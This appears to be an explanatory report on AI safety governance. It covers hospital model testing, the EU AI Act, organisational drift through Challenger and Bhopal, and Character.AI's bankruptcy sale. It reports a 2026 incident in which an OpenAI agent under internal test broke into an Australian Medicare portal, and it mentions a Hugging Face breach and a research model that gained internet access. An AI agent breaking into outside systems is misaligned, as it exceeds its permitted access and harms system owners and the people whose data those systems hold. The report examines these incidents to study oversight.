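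The gap in model testing between independent hospitals and members of larger systems is growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. Money and expertise both seem to matter, since Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that developed their own models. Hospitals that can build a model already have staff who can test one, so those that buy models because they lack such staff depend most on the vendor's own checks.

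These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. They are self-reported, only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and a hospital could count a single test at the time of purchase. Another 15% answered "don't know" on accuracy and 18% on monitoring after introduction. Since 82% had tested something for accuracy, only about 3% appear to have reported testing nothing. The intended respondent was the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. So at most hospitals that did not report accuracy testing, that person didn't know whether anyone was doing it.

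On paper, someone is usually in charge. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals named more than one body accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. The researchers compared this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. Such overlap helps only if people don't check less often because of it. If two committees count on each other and each does a check only 60% of the time, the check gets done 84% of the time, which is less reliable than one committee doing it 90% of the time. The researchers did not ask what each body actually did.

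Poorer hospitals test less partly because of the work involved. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours. At that rate, a hospital with 20 models would need 1,150 hours to audit them all once, or nearly seven months of one person's full-time work. Each vendor update could require repeating part of the audit.

### The Medicare breach that took three months to report

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was an outsider and could learn of the break-in only by detecting it or being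 told.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it emailed Services Australia, and the last nine within the Australian government.

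OpenAI said it spent the time before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had far more records to sort than Anthropic, which took three days to notify the organisations it had identified. But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later. Meanwhile, the portal's weakness remained unrepaired, and only OpenAI could tell the agency about it.

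OpenAI's email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. Staff began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", so staff may have treated the message as another tip to verify, when it was also notice of a break-in. Sowetan's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health dept website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. A call to a named official would probably have saved several days.

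Services Australia's record suggests that a legal deadline would not be enough. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covered an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 71% of cases, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it, even though the law gave it 30 days to assess one. Those breaches involved different information and a different duty, but they show that an organisation can be slow to report even when it knows whom to tell.

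Governments may never learn of some incidents because no law clearly requires anyone to report them. California, New York and Illinois have laws on reporting critical safety incidents at advanced AI developers, but LawAI, a legal research group, found it far from clear that these laws applied to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended model behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

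Australia plans to create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review. Under them, officials are to consider time limits for reporting, but the recommendations set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

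A reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after noticing it, but not the 54 days before that, when neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed it. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own security agencies had failed to detect the breach.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides some of this work by law. It uses the term *provider* for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. In the hospital example, the provider is the vendor, even if the vendor built the tool on another developer's model. The duties below apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices.

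Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys the system must follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities.

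Article 72 requires a provider to have a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after sale, throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. A tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Until then, hospitals and vendors have to settle most of these questions in their contracts.

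Together, the two articles would make it harder for a hospital and a vendor each to assume that the other was monitoring the tool, but version 2 could still go wrong unnoticed. The hospital has to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions, and if those do not call for local accuracy tests, it may not run any. The vendor has to collect performance data, but neither article clearly requires the hospital to find the patients the tool missed. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short. The rural hospital in the example needs 19 months of cases, and the outcomes of 180-day predictions like Penn's become known at about the time a hospital is allowed to delete the scores.

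Neither article requires a vendor to warn its customers before each update. Other parts of the Act require instructions that cover maintenance and software updates, and require a new assessment after a substantial modification. A small change that improves average accuracy might not count as substantial, even if it makes the tool worse at one hospital.

Articles 26 and 72 would not have helped in either of the 2026 incidents, even if the incidents had happened in Europe after the new dates. Both arose in internal tests, not from a customer's use of a high-risk product, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered were neither providers nor deployers. Separate EU rules, explained in a Code of Practice, cover serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. But they require reports to authorities, so the owner of a damaged system may still have to wait for someone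 to tell them about the incident.

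## How safety work loses priority and resources

A law or a contract can make an organisation responsible for a safety task, but somebody still has to pay for it every year. The money and attention can shrink without anyone deciding to accept more risk. A manager postpones a test to meet a deadline, nothing bad happens, and the next postponement is easier to justify. Safety researchers call this gradual loss of safety margin *drift*. They have studied it mostly in older industries such as spaceflight, shipping and chemicals, and it is less clear how well their findings apply to AI companies.

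### Rasmussen's model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained why drift tends to go in one direction. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries. An organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and makes its work unsafe if it crosses the third.

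Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people try out different ways of doing it. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers favour the cheaper variations and staff favour the easier ones, so practice moves away from the boundaries of unacceptable cost and workload and towards the safety boundary. Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but they may not know exactly where the safety boundary lies until somebody crosses it.

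Suppose a team reads 2,000 conversations a week to check an AI system's filter. In a busy week it reads 1,500 and finds nothing alarming, so it makes 1,500 the new target, then drops to 1,200 in the next busy week. Each cut saves money, and the team may still be reading enough to catch a new kind of misuse in time. But nobody on the team knows the minimum needed for that, which might be 1,000.

Rasmussen argued that extra layers of protection make drift harder to notice. When several safeguards cover the same hazard, neglecting one has no visible effect because the others still work. How close one department is to causing an accident then depends on what other departments have neglected. Rasmussen's example was the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable each tried to save money or time in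 their own area, and together they made the ship easy to capsize. Rasmussen thought that if one event doesn't trigger an accident in such a system, another probably will.

In Rasmussen's model, safety campaigns push practice back from the boundary only while they continue, because the pressure to save never stops. People also tend to use up a wider margin as they adapt to it. Rasmussen had more hope in showing people where the boundary is and letting them learn to work near it. The team checking the filter could plant known harmful conversations among the ones it reads, and measure how many it finds when it reads 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 a week. It would have to measure this itself, because the model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed.

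### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals called O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that year, traced the problem to the joint's design in the 1970s.

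Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. By March 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed. NASA approved the next launch on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985 an O-ring in a similar joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, against a forecast maximum of 0.070. NASA imposed a formal restriction on further launches and then waived it six times in a row.

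The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem normal because no disaster follows. In *System Effects*, she describes three things that kept it going at NASA. The first was the pattern of the warnings. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Extreme cases looked like one-off events, and once damage became frequent, it seemed to confirm that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

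Vaughan called the second a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets counted alongside engineering. NASA stopped flights to fix obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not spend time and money fully analysing an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

The third was *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides up its work keeps the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is. People throughout NASA knew about the damage to the O-rings, but senior reviewers depended on the project teams to tell them what it meant. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, an 18-page analysis included a warning that low temperature made leaks past the rings more likely. The analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the Presidential Commission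 found no mention of temperature in that review's report.

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers argued for a delay because of the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. NASA had more data than anyone used that night, but the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred at both high and low temperatures. Across all flights, there was damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a one in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

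Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's launch decisions to Russian roulette, saying the agency lowered its standards each time it got away with a risk. Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced the people involved that it was safe to fly. The disagreement affects the remedy, because punishment that may deter people who knowingly gamble does little about people who sincerely think they are safe.

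The record mostly supports Vaughan, since NASA backed its decisions with tests and calculations and discussed them in formal reviews. But by the end, not everyone shared the belief. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a catastrophe with loss of life. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, and later testified that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

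Before the Challenger accident, NASA had been cutting its safety staff while the shuttle flight rate rose. The Presidential Commission found that some safety offices reported to the managers whose work they checked. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a headquarters staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the night before the launch.

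After four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle operational and then made these cuts. They fit one of the patterns that Marais, Saleh and Leveson's *Archetypes for organizational safety* uses to explain why safety decisions often have unintended results. An earlier version, Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describes how frequent accidents lead to close oversight, which makes accidents rare. Oversight then looks expensive and unnecessary, so the organisation cuts it. Risk begins to rise, but accidents don't follow at once, so the cut looks harmless. When an accident happens, few people connect it with the cut made years before.

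This kind of complacency can develop without warning signs, unlike the normalisation of deviance, in which people see the signs and explain them away. Marais and Leveson also describe how organisations weaken their safety goals. Safety programmes cost money immediately but take time to show results, so managers under pressure lower the target or keep postponing the deadline. For example, an AI company might promise to fix serious flaws in its filters within 30 days, meet that deadline only 70% of the time, and then change the promise to 60 days. Its next report would show a much higher success rate even if its engineers worked no faster.

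### Several protections out of service at Bhopal

Challenger had one weak joint, but at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, several protections against a single hazard were all out of service at the same time. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, and started a violent reaction. More than 40 tons of gas escaped. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives an estimate of 3,800 immediate deaths and cites estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days.

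A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold, but staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. A scrubber designed to neutralise escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and a flare tower meant to burn it had been out of service for three months. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) also lists a water curtain as unavailable.

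The refrigeration had been off since June. *UCC's Report*, a campaign site's page that quotes the investigation by the plant's parent company, Union Carbide, gives the tank's temperature as 15 to 20°C when it should have been about 0°C. The company's investigators acknowledged that the contents of a colder tank would have reacted more slowly, leaving much more time to respond. Union Carbide has blamed sabotage for the water in the tank, but Broughton says numerous independent sources dispute this. The protections were supposed to limit the damage whatever set off the reaction.

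Money was short, demand for pesticides had fallen, and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July 1984 its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. Getting repairs approved is hard when a plant is due to close, but while the chemical was in the tank, the hazard was as great as before.

Earlier savings had also made an accident more likely. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) describes how the builders used carbon steel for the tank's vent pipes because it was cheaper than stainless steel. Carbon steel rusts, but a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out. When the pumps that moved the chemical proved unreliable, staff began to push it out with nitrogen pressure instead, which meant closing a valve and interrupting the flow that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted, the rust caused solid deposits, and staff washed the deposits out with water,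 which had to be kept out of the tank.

Neglecting several protections at the same time is much more dangerous than neglecting them at different times. Suppose a plant has four protections and each is out of service 10% of the time. If the outages are independent, all four are out together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose money is tight a fifth of the time, and each protection is out 40% of the time during those periods and 2.5% of the time otherwise. The average for each is still 10%, but even if outages are independent within each period, all four are out together 0.5% of the time, or about 45 hours a year. Multiplying the four averages would underestimate this time by a factor of about 50.

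Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their risk models, which tend to use the failure rates of properly maintained parts. One budget cut can weaken an AI company's filter, monitors and review team at the same time, even if they use different technology and miss different problems.

### Why a quiet record misleads

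Organisations often justify a cut by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. If each release of an AI system has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident, independently of the others, the probability of *n* releases without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of an accident is 0.5% per release, the chance of ten releases without an accident is 95%. If the risk is 2%, four times as high, the chance is 82%. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should put the chance of the lower one at 54% after ten releases without an accident, so those releases are almost no evidence of which risk is correct.

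| Risk per release | 10 releases without an accident | 24 releases | 150 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 89% | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 62% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 29% | 0.05% |

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. Even if the risk had been 5% per flight, there would have been a 29% chance of a record that good. An AI company would need about 150 releases without a serious failure to make a 2% risk per release implausible, and few will release that many comparable models.

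Drift makes the record even less useful, because the risk rises as the record grows. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by half with each release. The chance that the first ten releases all go well is still 89%, so the company would probably have a perfect record before the eleventh. That release would have a risk of 5.8%, the highest so far.

Small failures are more informative than large ones because there are more of them. One of the space shuttle's first nine flights had O-ring damage in the main booster joints. More than half of the next 16, including Challenger's last, had some damage or leakage there. If the problem had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of so few cases in the first nine would have been at most about 3%. The Presidential Commission found that nobody at NASA had done this kind of trend analysis. An AI company has similar data in its alerts, blocked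 requests and stopped runs, provided that staff keep recording them consistently when models change.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argued in September that the companies building the most advanced AI are prone to the same process. They compared Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and applied four mechanisms from earlier research:

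- *Production pressure* makes delay costly, until the people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
- *False assurance* comes from treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps what safety staff know from the people who decide.
- *Eroded oversight* results when regulators gradually come to rely on the companies they regulate.

Barkett and colleagues believe all four now operate at AI companies at once. They also argue that a company can complete every required safety process and still drift, because drift happens through those processes. NASA, for example, repeatedly approved the O-ring damage in its launch reviews.

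Some events at OpenAI fit this account. Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update had to outweigh good test results, and two teams may not have shared their warning signs with each other before the Hugging Face breach. The idea of eroded oversight fits AI less well, because AI never had a strong regulator like the one in American aviation that came to depend on Boeing. Outside oversight of AI is weak, but it has been growing through new laws in several American states and the EU.

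The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because all three ended in disaster. Suppose 90% of the organisations that had disasters were under heavy production pressure, and so were 90% of those that had none. Production pressure would then be useless for predicting which organisations fail, but a study of disasters alone could not reveal this. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation and rail. They take this as a sign that the process is general. It also means the process is common in industries where most organisations go years without a disaster, so finding it at an AI company would not show that a disaster is likely.

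The researchers acknowledge much of this. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. They describe the AI evidence as consistent with normalisation but not proof of it, since companies that are learning under difficult conditions might also revise their policies and lose staff. They also note that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were.

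One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance is to look at how its safety policies change. If it is learning, the policies should change when new safety information arrives. If it is normalising deviance, they should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow what competitors do.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it requires as its models become more capable. Under the earlier version, the company had committed to hold back if its safety measures were inadequate. Under the new one, it no longer promised to do so unconditionally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

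By the proposed test, this looks like normalisation, because Anthropic weakened its central commitment mainly in response to competition. Yet Anthropic announced the change and argued for it in public, whereas the managers in Vaughan's account did not think they were accepting more danger. The test can show that a company is responding to its rivals, but not whether it is doing so knowingly. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will hold back.

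Two months later, Anthropic began the security drive that took product engineers off their usual work. Within one spring, the company had weakened its written commitment and put more resources into part of its safety work. Someone who followed only the policy would have concluded that safety was losing priority, the opposite of what the staffing suggested.

### Reorganisations and pauses

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied this. If the company moved the team's members to other departments, the two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as disbanding. Neither account establishes whether the same people still do the same tests, with as much time and as much influence over a release, which is the more important question.

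Former employees of xAI said that safety had been neglected there. Elon Musk, who runs the company, replied that safety is everyone's job. His view is defensible, since separate safety offices can be ignored. NASA's were so marginal that nobody consulted them about Challenger. Rasmussen expected that as regulators moved from detailed rules to general goals, separate safety departments would become obsolete and ordinary managers would take over their work. But Rasmussen also noted that safety then becomes one criterion among many in daily decisions, where the pressure to cut costs is strongest. Kroll and colleagues favour dedicated senior safety roles for this kind of reason. At xAI, shared responsibility for safety did not stop somebody from changing Grok's instructions in May 2025 without the required review.

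Former employees can give valuable accounts of a company because they have worked inside it. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing statements by people who left OpenAI and other laboratories with the dates of policy changes and competitors' releases. This would be better than relying on any single account, but people who resign in protest are more likely to speak publicly than satisfied employees who stay, and those who stay also have reasons to keep quiet about problems.

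OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that safety sometimes prevails over commercial pressure. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A company that stops training its best models for 11 days can lose part of its lead over competitors, which is a bigger sacrifice than announcing a new policy.

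But both pauses followed obvious failures. NASA also stopped flights for obvious threats during the years it was accepting damaged O-rings. A better test of drift is how a company treats ambiguous problems. In June, OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert that turned out to be important. A pause also doesn't prevent later drift. NASA stopped flying for more than two and a half years after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after years of treating damage from loose insulating foam as normal.

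### Better measures than an organisation chart

NASA's history also shows why organisation charts are weak evidence of a safety office's authority. After Challenger, the agency created a new safety office at headquarters under a senior official. Marais and Leveson report that NASA presented this as one of its most significant improvements. But according to Vaughan, the new office never got the direct authority over safety that the Presidential Commission had recommended. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check, so the people who wanted to launch controlled their budgets.

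The safety work done on each release can also shrink while the organisation chart stays the same. If a team of 20 tests four releases a year, it has five person-years for each. If the company moves to ten releases a year and expands the team to 30, it can truthfully announce a 50% increase in safety staff, but each release gets three person-years.

Measures of the work itself are more useful, although people can distort these too.

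| Measure | Sign that safety work is losing priority | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time per release | Fewer staff hours, or fewer days between the final version and the launch | Automation may save time without making the tests worse |
| Age of the safety backlog | Known problems stay open for longer | Staff may close problems they have not solved |
| Overdue fixes | More repairs miss their original deadline | Managers may move the deadline |
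| Exceptions to safety rules | More waivers, or repeated renewals of the same one | Managers may relax the rule so that nobody needs a waiver |
| Safeguards out of service | Longer outages, or several at once | A safeguard can be running and still miss what it should catch |

Some of these measures would have given clear warnings in the older cases. NASA had recorded six waivers in a row before Challenger flew, and at Bhopal a weekly list of protections out of service would have grown from one in June to three by mid-November. Changes over time matter more than the level in any one month, since a company that looks harder for problems will have a longer backlog at first.

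Companies rarely give outsiders figures on their safety work. Australia's online safety regulator had to use legal powers to get Twitter's figures on staff cuts and response times. AI companies could regularly publish similar figures without revealing how their safeguards work, because attackers can't learn what needs fixing from the number of overdue fixes.

Counts of closed safety problems need checking, because a problem can be marked closed before anyone has solved it. In December 1985 a NASA director wanted long-standing problems closed, particularly those open for six months or more. Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed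 the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, so it did not come up in the final review as an open restriction. A NASA manager later called the entry an error. An outside evaluator could catch such errors at an AI company by picking 20 closed problems at random and checking whether each had been solved. If a fifth of the company's closures were false, the sample would include at least one about 99% of the time.

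## When the organisation closes, sells or withdraws a system

Drift usually takes years, but safety work can also stop within weeks if a company runs out of money or drops a product. The resulting harm depends largely on whether the AI system stops too. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers stops working when the developer stops paying for them. The danger is greater when the system outlasts the organisation that looked after it, as at Bhopal, where the tank stayed full while managers prepared the plant for sale.

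### Four endings

In a *bankruptcy*, a court supervises a company that can't pay its debts, and the company may keep operating while it looks for a buyer. In a *sale*, a new owner takes over the system. In a *withdrawal*, a company that may be financially healthy stops offering a product. In a *release of a model's weights*, the developer lets other people download the model and run it themselves. The developer may keep improving its own version, but it no longer looks after the copies.

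| Ending | Safety functions that stop | Functions that pass to someone else | What nobody can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Any that the remaining money and staff can't cover | Major spending decisions, which need the court's approval | If the company closes, explain old incidents whose records are gone |
| Sale | Work done by staff who don't move to the buyer | Filtering, account enforcement, alert review and updates | Recover knowledge that only departed staff had |
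| Withdrawal | Filtering, review and updates, along with the service itself | Support for users, which falls to families, clinicians or deployers | Restore the service, unless the developer kept the model |
| Release of weights | The developer's monitoring, enforcement and rollback, for every outside copy | All upkeep, to whoever runs each copy | Recall every copy or repair them all |

Withdrawing a system ends the risk of new harmful answers from it, but can hurt people who depend on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

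### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to AI characters, including some that pose as therapists. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families sued too. *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears* (Duffy, 2025) describes the protections the company then added, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line, changes to the model for under-18s, and an optional weekly email to parents. *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff* (Harrison Dupré) reports that the company was also recruiting contractors to review flagged content.

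Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. By late summer its managers feared that it would not survive the loss of staff. Disney, which wanted to license the technology, hired most of the employees in September and let them keep the service running during the sale. The company would close the platform if nobody offered to operate it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

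Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any buyer should protect users' conversations and improve the app's safety features. They set nine conditions for a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the template contract that the company filed in November.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company, as the opening bidder. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), a Brazilian news report, identified the bidder's backer as an investment fund, Octave Fund I. In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the deal or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) reported more than 21 million American accounts,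 including more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and Character.ai valued the whole bid at more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company said that the platform would continue to operate, that existing users would keep their characters and chats, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s.

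That is a real concession to the states, but it covers only users the company knows are under 18. If 5% of the roughly 19 million other American accounts belonged to minors who gave a false age, about 950,000 children's accounts would still be transferred. Jones (2026) adds in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting children's chats does not remove what the models learned from them.

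The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. On 3 December the attorneys general and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Neither the platform sale nor Disney's licence is final until the judge approves it.

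### What the buyer has to keep

The contract that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed on 16 November did not oblige it to keep any safety feature. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found no commitment by the buyer to follow privacy or safety rules after the sale. Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks expire when the deal closes. According to the Oregon Attorney General, the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer.

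The exclusion of minors' accounts suggests that some terms changed after November. But the company mentioned no duty to keep particular features or staff when it announced the auction result. It said only that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, a statement of intent that the new owner could abandon if its finances worsened.

The judge could write safety duties into the order approving the sale, although the November contract required that the order impose only obligations the buyer had accepted. If the judge insisted, the buyer might withdraw. The company has named a backup bidder, but if that deal failed too, the app might close. Closure may be an acceptable risk to the states but not to a user with two years of saved conversations.

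A buyer can accept limits even in a bankruptcy sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit won the auction with a $305 million bid and agreed to new limits on the use of customers' DNA data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). But as a founder, Wojcicki had more reason than an investment fund to care about the company's reputation.

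State law may protect users more than the contract does. According to the Oregon Attorney General, chatbot safety laws in several states take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the expected closing date. They would apply to whoever runs the app. Without these laws, Character.AI's restrictions on minors are voluntary. *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, published by Alaska Native News, reported Mills's concern that a future buyer could reverse the restrictions.

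Staffing is probably the weakest point. Disney agreed to hire at least 60 people, most of the workforce, whose combined pay is an estimated $60 million a year, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Disney's licence to parts of the safety systems is not exclusive, so the new owner can use the same software, but it will have to find other people to run it. Losing $5 million a month in pay would cut the company's losses by more than half, so the cheapest way to make the app profitable is to run it with far fewer people.

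Privacy and safety can also conflict in a sale. The data for sale included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A stranger should not be able to buy a list of people who may be suicidal, but a new safety team without these records would have to identify those users again. A court could allow the transfer of the scores for safety work and forbid resale or any other use.

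### Copies that nobody can recall

Whoever owns Character.AI can still change its filters for every user at once, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't do this for copies that other people run. It also can't see how those copies are used, close an abuser's account or roll back a faulty version. Every step of monitoring and correction is now up to the people who run the copies, whom the developer may not know. If the developer publishes a repaired model, they decide whether to switch to it. They can also remove the original safeguards, including by retraining the model to refuse fewer requests.

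Regulators face the same limit. Jones cites a 2022 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models it had built from young children's data. Such an order works when one company holds the model. If the model had been released for download, the order could make the developer delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it would not remove the copies on private computers around the world.

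Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reported in 2025 that Character.AI relied increasingly on released models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. The company added its own pop-ups, age rules and reviewers. If it closed, those protections would disappear, but anyone could still use the same models to build a companion app without them.

Supporters of open models reply that thousands of independent users can find and fix faults that one company would miss. The arithmetic is on their side as far as finding goes. If each of *m* users has an independent probability *q* of noticing a fault in a given month, the probability that at least one of them does is

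1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

With 500 users and an independent 1% chance for each, the chance of it happening with at least one of them is more than 99%. Outsiders can also keep a model useful after its developer has lost interest, and a hospital that runs its own copy won't have it unexpectedly replaced by an untested version 2.

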